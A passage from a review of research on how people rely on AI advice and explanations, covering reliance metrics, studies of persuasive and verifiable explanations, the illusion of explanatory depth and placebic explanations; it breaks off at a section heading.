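Since there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one. Measured by reliance, A is the better explanation, because the user accepts 90 answers with A and 72 with B. But the user makes 90 right decisions with B and only 66 with A. The AI alone would do better than the user does with A, so a lender using A could improve its decisions by accepting every answer the AI gives. With A, the user accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, as they would if they accepted nine answers in ten without reading them.

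### Telling good reliance from bad

One remedy is to count how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. But Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that someone who already had the right answer, and then sees the AI give the same one, seems to have relied on the AI appropriately even if they ignored it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice, leave out the cases where the AI merely confirms that decision, and calculate two ratios from the rest.

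Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person is wrong at first and the AI is right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases where the person is right at first and the AI is wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. To calculate them for explanations A and B, suppose that the user would get 65 of the 100 cases right alone: 40 of the 70 that the AI gets right and 25 of the 30 that it gets wrong. Suppose also that the user never abandons an answer that the AI confirms. The AI could then correct the user in 30 cases and mislead them in 25. With A, the user accepts 23 of the 30 corrections (RAIR 0.77) but resists the wrong advice in only 3 of the 25 cases (RSR 0.12). With B, the user accepts 26 corrections (0.87)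 and resists wrong advice 24 times (0.96). So the two explanations are fairly close in how well they help the user accept corrections, and the damage from A comes almost entirely from right answers that the user gives up.

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't distinguish between following the AI too often or too rarely and following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. They separate the two by comparing real users with a hypothetical, perfectly rational one, who sees the case, the real user's answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right.

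Their calculation uses four scores. R₀ is the score from always following the better of the two parties, which here means the AI, so it is 70. R is the rational user's score. If every case contains enough information to tell who is right, this is 95, because in 5 cases both the user and the AI are wrong. P is the real user's score. Rₘ is what the rational user would score if forced to follow the AI in as many disagreements as the real user did. The losses are then:

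reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − P) ÷ (R − R₀)

With A, the user follows the AI in 45 of the 55 disagreements, while a rational user would follow it in only 30. A rational user who had to follow it 45 times would accept all 30 corrections and 15 pieces of wrong advice, for a score of 80. The actual score is 66, which is 29 points below the best possible score. The user loses 15 of those points by following the AI too often and 14 by following it in the wrong cases.

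| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 72% |
| Switching rate | 82% | 49% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Reliance loss | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.56 | 0.08 |

These failings have different remedies. Telling people the AI's accuracy might be enough if they misjudge how good it is overall. If they cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, they need help with individual cases, which explanations are supposed to provide.

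Reliance can also be sensible and still turn out badly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications that get identical advice from an AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If researchers judge reliance by the outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy, and call reliance appropriate when people follow the AI in cases where it is more likely than they are to be right. This is fairer, but researchers must then estimate those likelihoods, while outcomes are already recorded.

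Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 papers into three views of reliance. Ten take the traditional view, which uses only the AI's advice and the person's final decision. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and also use the person's first decision. The remaining two take what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, which comes from work by Federico Cabitza and colleagues and concerns how far the technology pulls people towards good or bad decisions. Replacing a wrong answer with the AI's right one is appropriate reliance in the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

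Different ways of calculating overreliance can also give conflicting numbers. With explanation A, the user accepts 27 of the AI's 30 wrong answers, which can be reported as 90% overreliance. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that counts only the cases where the user gave up a right first answer, and divides them by all the initial disagreements, which gives 22 out of 55, or 40%. Anyone comparing overreliance between papers has to check which calculation each one used.

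### What explanations do to reliance

Many early experiments used an AI that was far better than the people it advised. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. When the gap is that large, almost anything that makes people follow the AI more will improve their decisions. Guo and colleagues recount that people who saw the AI's verdict with randomly placed highlights followed it more often and did better than people who saw the verdict alone. Both groups would have done better still by always following the AI. The random highlights carried no information about the AI's reasons, so neither the extra reliance nor the extra accuracy can show that they were a good explanation.

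In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed a harder test by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave written arguments for the logic answers.

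People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone on every task. But adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing only the AI's recommendation and confidence figure. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure did not significantly improve decisions either. Bansal and colleagues suggest that highlights can mislead. For example, if a review opens with praise but ends in disappointment, someone who sees only the praise highlighted may stop reading there.

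Bansal and colleagues suspected that people had relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the logic questions and agreed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little, and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of that second loss is uncertain because the main calculation assumes a rational user knows the answer to every question. Guo and colleagues also ran a more cautious calculation, which supported the same conclusion.

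Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white box paradox" for cases where a plausible explanation persuades someone to follow wrong advice. A "white box" is a system whose workings people can see, which should make errors easier to catch.

Explanations written by large language models can be much more fluent than highlighted words. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether this fluency changes the result. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After some practice, each person made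 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .44), but it did affect how often people followed the AI (p = .03). The clearest difference was between neutral explanations and no explanation. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness, but it tapered off with the explanations meant to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Those explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment did not fully isolate the effect of persuasiveness.

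To see why extra reliance had not improved accuracy, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the gap was widest among those who saw no explanation. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. This analysis was exploratory, and so were two others. People who saw extremely persuasive explanations took longer to decide, although the times varied a great deal. About 23% of people who saw either kind of persuasive explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that persuasion makes people worse at spotting errors is therefore only suggestive. There is stronger evidence that reliance can rise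 without any gain in accuracy, because the researchers had planned those comparisons in advance.

Even a measure of appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at resisting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

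Suppose, for example, that an AI is right 70% of the time and that explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Appropriate reliance then rises by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points, although people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI were right 30% of the time, the same explanations would lower appropriate reliance by 4 points. Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios avoid this problem if researchers report them separately. In their experiment with 200 people, explanations that showed which features mattered increased relative AI reliance but did not significantly change relative self-reliance.

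Other styles of explanation have not done much better. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, gave 274 people AI advice with no explanation, with important features marked, with similar examples, or with both. None of the explanations improved reliance compared with advice alone. Examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

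### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld explain these results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not. They use the example of an AI that says whether there is a way through a maze. Someone who sees only "yes" has to trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its path, they can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes much less time than finding a path. Many problems in computer science are also slow to solve but quick to check.

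The same type of explanation can be useful for one task and nearly useless for another. Highlighted words in a review may correctly show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to know whether the AI's verdict is right. If the question is instead where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence in a reliable encyclopedia saying that he was born in Ulm, the reader can check the answer at a glance.

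Predictions about people are especially hard to check. No explanation lets a loan officer verify that a borrower will default next year, because the default has not happened yet. An explanation might still reveal an obvious mistake, such as software relying on a mark outside the lungs to diagnose lung disease. Fok and Weld think that this seldom helps, because an AI can be wrong for a believable reason or right for a bad one. Even in a maze, checking may settle only part of the question, since a path that runs through a wall shows that the AI's solution is bad, but not whether the maze has a solution.

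To support their account, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that in 24 of them, the explanations did not let people check the answer. In 21 of those 24, people with AI help failed to beat both the AI alone and people working alone. In the other three, people with AI help beat both, but they also did so when the AI gave no explanations. In all five cases where they judge that people could check the answer, people with AI help did better than either alone.

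The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were known. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues had pointed out that it did not report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used. Without that figure, it is hard to know whether people helped by the AI did better than the AI alone.

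Experiments that vary how hard an explanation is to check provide better evidence. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. When checking takes as much effort as doing the task, accepting the answer unchecked can be reasonable. They ran five studies, some using mazes. As they predicted, easy-to-use explanations reduced overreliance, and people engaged with explanations more when a right answer earned more money. A low reliance score may therefore reflect participants' pay or the task's difficulty as well as the explanation's quality.

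*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic study, based on two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Choosing one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59% of the time, and always choosing the better AI 78%.

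Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12% more appropriate switching. This fits Fok and Weld's account, since players could see the question and check whether a clue supported the answer. However, Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the AIs that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. When teams revised an answer, they followed an explanation in only 4% of cases, compared with 55% for agreement between the AIs.

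The best signs that an AI's answer was correct were that its explanation showed an understanding of the question and reasoned coherently, but the players were more influenced by quotation marks and by how closely the wording matched the question. Of the leading features, only citing evidence predicted both whether an answer was right and whether players chose it. A developer could therefore increase reliance by adding quotations without improving the explanation.

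In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues studied what happens when good advice comes with a bad explanation. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but said that the other words were all colours, when they were all names of flowers. The students did significantly worse on puzzles where a right answer came with a misleading explanation than on those where the explanation was sound, but they were not significantly less confident. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect", because people's opinion of the explanation affects their opinion of the advice. The study was small, and the misleading and sound explanations came with different puzzles, so some of the difference may be due to harder puzzles.

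### Good reliance on a false explanation

The misleading explanations in that experiment were false about the puzzles or irrelevant to them. The experiment did not test whether explanations truly reported how an AI had reached its answers, since the chatbot was only a simulation. The reliance measures also leave out what drove the AI's output. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios depend on the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the truth, and Guo and colleagues' losses depend on how good the final decisions are.

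Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, it is largely irrelevant whether an explanation is faithful to the system, as long as it helps the person check the answer. In the maze example, the AI might have guessed that there was a way through and worked out the path afterwards, but the path would be just as easy to check.

A score for appropriate reliance therefore depends on the person, the task and the advice as well as the explanation. Two people who use the same explanation equally well can still differ in accuracy. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who are sorting pictures into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them see exactly when it is right, and they classify the rest themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly,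 and the difference in accuracy comes entirely from their own ability.

If the only aim is good decisions, a researcher can reasonably test the person, system and explanation together, but this doesn't show whether the explanation reflects how the system reached its output. For example, a lender's software might mark an application as fraudulent because of the applicant's postcode, while the explanation, written by a language model, is that the employer on the payslip does not exist. The loan officer confirms this in the company register and rightly refuses the loan. Her reliance is appropriate and the explanation helped her, but it didn't reveal that the software had used the postcode, and the software will also count that postcode against honest applicants.

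## Reported and demonstrated understanding

Developers often intend explanations to teach people how a system works, as well as to help them with individual decisions. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, this understanding comes before trust and reliance, so researchers might do better to measure it directly.

### Feeling, stating and predicting

A researcher can ask people how well they understand a system, how it works, or what it will do, and these measures can give different results. For example, the lender's system adds and subtracts points and accepts anyone with 600 or more. After reading some refusal letters, a loan officer says she understands the system well. But she wrongly describes it as refusing people who owe more than 40% of their income, when the system never compares debt with income.

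Even so, she would predict many decisions correctly. The system refused the applicant with £14,000 of debt and an income of £31,000, and it accepts the typical applicant, who has £5,000 of debt and an income of £28,000. Both decisions fit her theory. Her theory would fail for someone who owes £8,000 on an income of £16,000, has missed no payments and has spent three years at the same address. She would expect a refusal, but the system would award 604 points and approve the loan. Her score on a prediction test therefore depends on whether the researcher includes applicants like this one.

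### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this with everyday objects such as zips and can openers. After seeing examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, participants rated how well they understood 48 items on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

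Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as the names of capital cities), stories or procedures. One likely reason is that people know whether they can name a capital but are much less sure what a full explanation of a zip would contain. People who can name the parts of something may also assume they know how the parts work together.

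*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Questionnaires about AI have the same ambiguity, because people who agree that they understand how a system works may mean only that they know how to use it.

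When people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, some of the fall may come from a general increase in modesty rather than from finding a particular gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers people's ratings.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of AI create the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. The estimates came from a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees and was too complicated to follow by hand. The explanations were Shapley values, with details that raised the estimated risk shown in red and those that lowered it in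 blue. Participants could call up more requests or invent borrowers to see what the AI would predict.

Forty people took part by video call with a researcher present, and another 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the inputs, and 7 meant they thought they also knew the effects of particular values and how these might interact.

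| Stage | With a researcher | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

With a researcher present, writing an explanation significantly lowered participants' ratings, as it had in the original experiments. Online, it made no significant difference, and ratings fell only after participants saw their results. The online participants spent less time writing and explored the explanations for an average of 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 minutes for the others. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to yourself corrects overconfidence only if you are willing to make the effort. Adding a text box to an online questionnaire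 may therefore do little to make respondents' ratings more realistic.

The test had eight questions, most of which asked people to predict the AI's estimate for a new borrower. People got an average of 2.85 right with a researcher present and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing, so they had learned only a little. The explanations significantly raised the average online rating, from 4.33 to 4.75, so a study that stopped there would have reported a success. By the end, however, the average had fallen below 4.33.

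Part of that last drop in ratings may have been disappointment with a low mark. All participants went through the stages in the same order, and there was no comparison group. Online participants who got five of the eight questions right, far better than guessing, still lowered their ratings on average.

Six of the participants thought aloud as they worked. All six realised that the inputs interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some remembered a pattern such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and missed that another input, such as gender, also mattered. Shapley values give each input a single number for one loan, even if that input's effect depends on the others. People can understand each number and still have a poor idea of what the system will do with the next borrower.

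Expertise may not prevent this. Chromik and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists took the output of explanation tools at face value and failed to use it to find problems in the data or the model.

### Is the feeling evidence of truth?

Philosophers have debated whether a sense of understanding is a sign that an explanation is true. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that it is not. He grants that the feeling strongly affects which explanations people accept, and that they often stop looking for others once they have it. But generations of alchemists presumably had the same feeling, as did the physician Galen when he mistakenly blamed melancholy on black bile.

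Trout traces the feeling partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. When they later asked the same people to recall their estimates, people remembered giving higher odds than they had to the events they thought had happened. Among those asked three to six months later, 84% showed the bias. Explanations also come after the event, so an outcome can seem inevitable once someone has offered a reason for it. An applicant who already knows the lender refused her may find almost any sensible reason convincing.

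The other source is overconfidence. In another experiment that Trout describes, people answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that they were right. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99% of the time, but only 73% were. Physicists and economists have shown the same bias when reasoning about their own subjects.

Trout concludes that the feeling of understanding is a valid sign of real understanding only when the explanation is accurate. If so, the feeling cannot help anyone find out whether an explanation is accurate. However, a long list of mistakes does not prove that the feeling carries no information. Trout notes that Darwin found natural selection a very satisfying explanation, and it was a good one. To show that the feeling is useless, Trout would need to compare how often it accompanies true explanations with how often it accompanies false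 ones.

Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, takes a more moderate view. He argues that people's ability to grasp why things happen is "conditionally reliable", meaning it works well if their background beliefs are good. Even then it can fail, as when someone finds that the fridge is warm and the light is off, notices that it is unplugged, and feels that they understand why it stopped working. In fact, the fridge had short-circuited, and someone else unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. But a person who knows that fridges need electricity will be right about most unplugged fridges, unlike someone who thinks the CIA is behind every household fault.

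De Regt (2004) rejects Trout's approach more directly. *Making Sense of Understanding* defends a pragmatic conception of understanding and argues that understanding in this sense matters for knowledge. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that De Regt had fundamentally misinterpreted him. Trout's original paper does leave room for genuine understanding, and it mainly criticizes the feeling of understanding.

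The feeling of understanding might become more reliable if people regularly found out whether they were right. Trout mentions in a footnote that a demanding programme of specially prepared feedback can eliminate overconfidence, but he thinks scientists rarely get anything like it. People who use AI could easily get some feedback by predicting what a system will do, running it and checking whether they were right. Doing this finally lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding in Chromik and colleagues' online study.

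Such feedback covers the system's outputs, though, not its reasons. The loan officer who thinks the system compares debt with income would be right about one applicant after another, and might become more confident in a false account. Applicants usually see only one decision, so they get even less feedback. Grimm's condition is also hard for them to meet, because most people know much less about machine learning than about fridges.

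### Predicting what the system will do

Forward simulation tests people's understanding of a system by asking them to predict its outputs rather than rate their understanding themselves. Typically, they first study some cases with the outputs shown.

The test works only if people have to learn about the system from the explanations to answer correctly. If the lender's letter says that the applicant seems to be finding repayments difficult, anyone could tell that the lender refused the loan, even if they had learned nothing about how the system decides. People could also guess, without any explanation, that a lender will refuse someone with enormous debts. And if the system refuses 80% of applicants, a person who always answers "refuse" will score 80%. A fair test therefore needs explanations that do not reveal the answer, a comparison group without explanations, and a balanced set of outputs.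 It should also include cases like the applicant with 604 points, where a plausible but wrong theory gives the wrong prediction.

Even a well-designed prediction test may not show which explanations help people make decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues examined this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), with two online experiments and an in-person study in which people thought aloud. The AI judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level and explained its answers with either examples or general rules. In the artificial task, people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. In the realistic task, they judged the meal themselves with the AI's help. Results on the artificial task did not predict results on the realistic one. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict their performance either,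 even when they gave them after the realistic task.

People who can predict an AI's answers, including its mistakes, may still not decide well with its help, because that requires noticing the mistakes and rejecting them. For example, a loan officer could predict every refusal an AI would make without knowing which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, accept that results from prediction tests may not carry over to decisions, but they call prediction a minimal requirement. They argue that if explanations don't help people predict an AI in a simple, controlled setting, the explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is reasonable when people need to understand the system to make good decisions, but sometimes they don't need to. In Fok and Weld's maze, a person can check the AI's path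 without knowing what the AI would do in the next maze.

### Explanations that are partly correct

Forward simulation can also show whether people learn more from more correct explanations. Baer and colleagues recount that Colin and colleagues had earlier found no clear link between the correctness scores of image explanations and how well people could predict the model's output. With some sets of images, higher scores went with worse predictions. But the explanations came from different methods and differed in appearance and complexity, either of which could have affected the results.

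Baer and colleagues therefore varied correctness on its own. They showed 200 people a series of wiggly curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each curve contained either an added peak, which made it class A, or an added valley, which made it class B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of a similar size, so people could not easily tell which part mattered. The "AI" was actually a rule the researchers had written, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be.

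The explanation was a coloured band over part of the curve, like the highlighting that many real tools produce. One group saw the band in the right place, while for the others the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part that mattered. The band showed people where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks and valleys made the difference. Each person practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted the answers for 20 more without feedback.

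| Correctness of explanations | People | Average prediction accuracy | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with 70% or 55% correctness than with full correctness, and significantly lower with 70% than with 85%. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because people were already close to the 50% they would get by guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The difference of 6.6 percentage points could have been chance, but the data were also compatible with a fall of almost 15 points.

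The group that saw fully correct explanations was split, which the averages don't show. Of its 51 members, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. When explanations were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations thus seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

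Some people also predicted the AI well without describing its rule correctly, or described the rule correctly without predicting well. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to say what they had learned. Trout describes experiments in which people became quicker and more accurate at recognising words in familiar voices without noticing that they were learning anything about the voices. An abstract curve is also difficult to describe in a sentence or two, and the researchers had to interpret short answers. In the group with 85% correctness, 17 people stated the rule, but only eight of them were good predictors.

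Participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct. Participants in these last two groups could barely predict the AI, and hardly any could state the rule. Reported understanding therefore fell with correctness, but in both groups far more participants claimed to understand the AI than could demonstrate it.

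The ratings also did not reliably show who understood. When explanations were fully correct, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between .28 and .43 for the five statements. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues conclude that self-reports may be least informative where they would matter most. Researchers who do not know whether an explanation is correct need a measure that also works for incorrect ones.

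Some of this pattern was bound to happen. Someone who guesses on 20 questions with two possible answers will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. In the group with 55% correctness, the standard deviation was 12.5 points, so most of the differences between people were probably luck, which no questionnaire could have predicted. The group with 85% correctness provides better evidence because its scores varied much more and some of its members predicted well, but most of its correlations were still near zero. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and the groups were small, so the finding needs to be replicated before others rely on it.

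The results on correctness itself, which came from planned comparisons, complicate the case for replacing user ratings with correctness scores. Raising correctness from 55% to 70% did not noticeably help participants, and even perfect explanations left many of them guessing. A small gain in correctness may therefore not help users, although developers often treat a higher score as an improvement for them. It could still matter to an auditor who needs an accurate record of what drove a decision.

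It is hard to say how large a gain would be enough with a real system. Baer and colleagues measured correctness by how much of the band covered the right part of the curve, and other measures can score the same explanation differently. They also used meaningless curves so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A loan officer's knowledge of debt and income might help her recognize a bad explanation, or it might make a false one more convincing. The simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment could not test whether people would notice when a correct explanation revealed a bad rule, such as deducting points for being born in March.

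## User biases that change ratings of explanations

People's ratings of an explanation depend partly on their cognitive biases, which are tendencies to misjudge things in a consistent direction. A bias pushes most people's ratings the same way, so it remains when a researcher averages many ratings, while mistakes that differ from person to person largely cancel out. The average therefore partly reflects things unrelated to how good the explanation is.

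### Reasons without content

People sometimes agree to a request because it comes with a reason, without considering whether the reason is good. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this on 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university. An experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages to copy asked to go first, and either gave no reason, claimed to be in a rush, or said "because I have to make copies". The last reason is placebic, since everyone at a copying machine has to make copies.

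Langer and colleagues thought that people handle many everyday situations by following a script, a familiar sequence that takes little thought. If the script for small favours is to agree whenever the person asking gives a reason, an empty reason should work as well as a real one, but a large favour should make people stop and think. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

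| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

The famous result for small favours comes from comparing two groups of only 15 people. Fourteen people agreed when given an empty reason, and nine agreed when given none. One of the two experimenters also knew what result the team expected.

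In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined the results for both sizes of favour and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. The difference between no reason and an empty one is 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. Folkes ran similar experiments at copying machines, and two of them, described in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the original result, though Gelman notes that Folkes used different wording and conditions. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one popular accounts repeat.

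### Empty explanations from AI systems

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on a mock-up of a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They randomly assigned 30 people with IT backgrounds to see no explanations, empty ones or real ones. An empty explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". A real one described how the app used someone's age, weight and height to work out a meal plan.

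Only two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight of the ten who saw empty explanations also agreed that these made it easier to understand how the algorithm worked. The real explanations had some advantage, since six people who saw them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three who saw empty ones.

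Participants were choosing meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. However, the empty explanation included a claim that the salad would give the best result, and the four people in that group who chose it said they wanted the best result for the mother. That claim may have persuaded them, rather than the presence of an explanation.

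Before its pension study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared empty and informative explanations on a task with right answers. People recruited online practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant, then solved more puzzles without it. The puzzles used forks, which attack two pieces at once, and pins, which hold a piece in place because moving it would expose a more valuable one. After a mistake in practice, everyone saw the best move. One group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and another got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

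Scores were higher for people who needed fewer moves and less time:

score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds)

| Explanations | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | .119 | .110 |
| Empty | .130 | .102 |
| Informative | .126 | .129 |

The informative group did significantly better on the test than the empty group (p = .024), but not significantly better than the group without explanations. The empty group had the best practice score and the worst test score, so a researcher who looked only at practice would have ranked the explanations wrongly.

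The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice or the assistant, or in how much explanatory power they thought the assistant had. Shymanski and colleagues had expected empty explanations to be more satisfying than none. One possible reason they found no significant difference is that the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people.

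The researchers took the similar ratings as support for their prediction that empty and informative explanations would satisfy people equally. But a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. Only 32 people in the empty group and 35 in the informative group filled in the survey. If ratings on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.3, for example, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6 points, so the study could have missed a difference of half a point. The researchers also dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished them, took too long or made too many mistakes. Dropping data after random assignment can make the groups no longer comparable.

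The larger pension study used a better method for showing that two ratings are alike. It used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin set in advance, here half a point. Satisfaction with the assistant was equivalent within that margin (p = .048). Perceived explanatory power was not shown to be equivalent (p = .416), but it did not differ significantly between the groups either, so it is unclear whether people noticed that the informative explanations explained more. Two of the three satisfaction statements were about enjoyment, which people might feel equally with any polite assistant. Empty explanations again did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice than no explanations did.

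Shymanski and colleagues review other experiments with mixed results. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed more with an AI classifier when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none. Liu found that empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. The copying-machine effect may therefore carry over to AI only in part. The chess and pension studies give stronger evidence that explanations can differ in how much they teach with almost no difference in how satisfied people are with them.

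### Explanations that point at the wrong things

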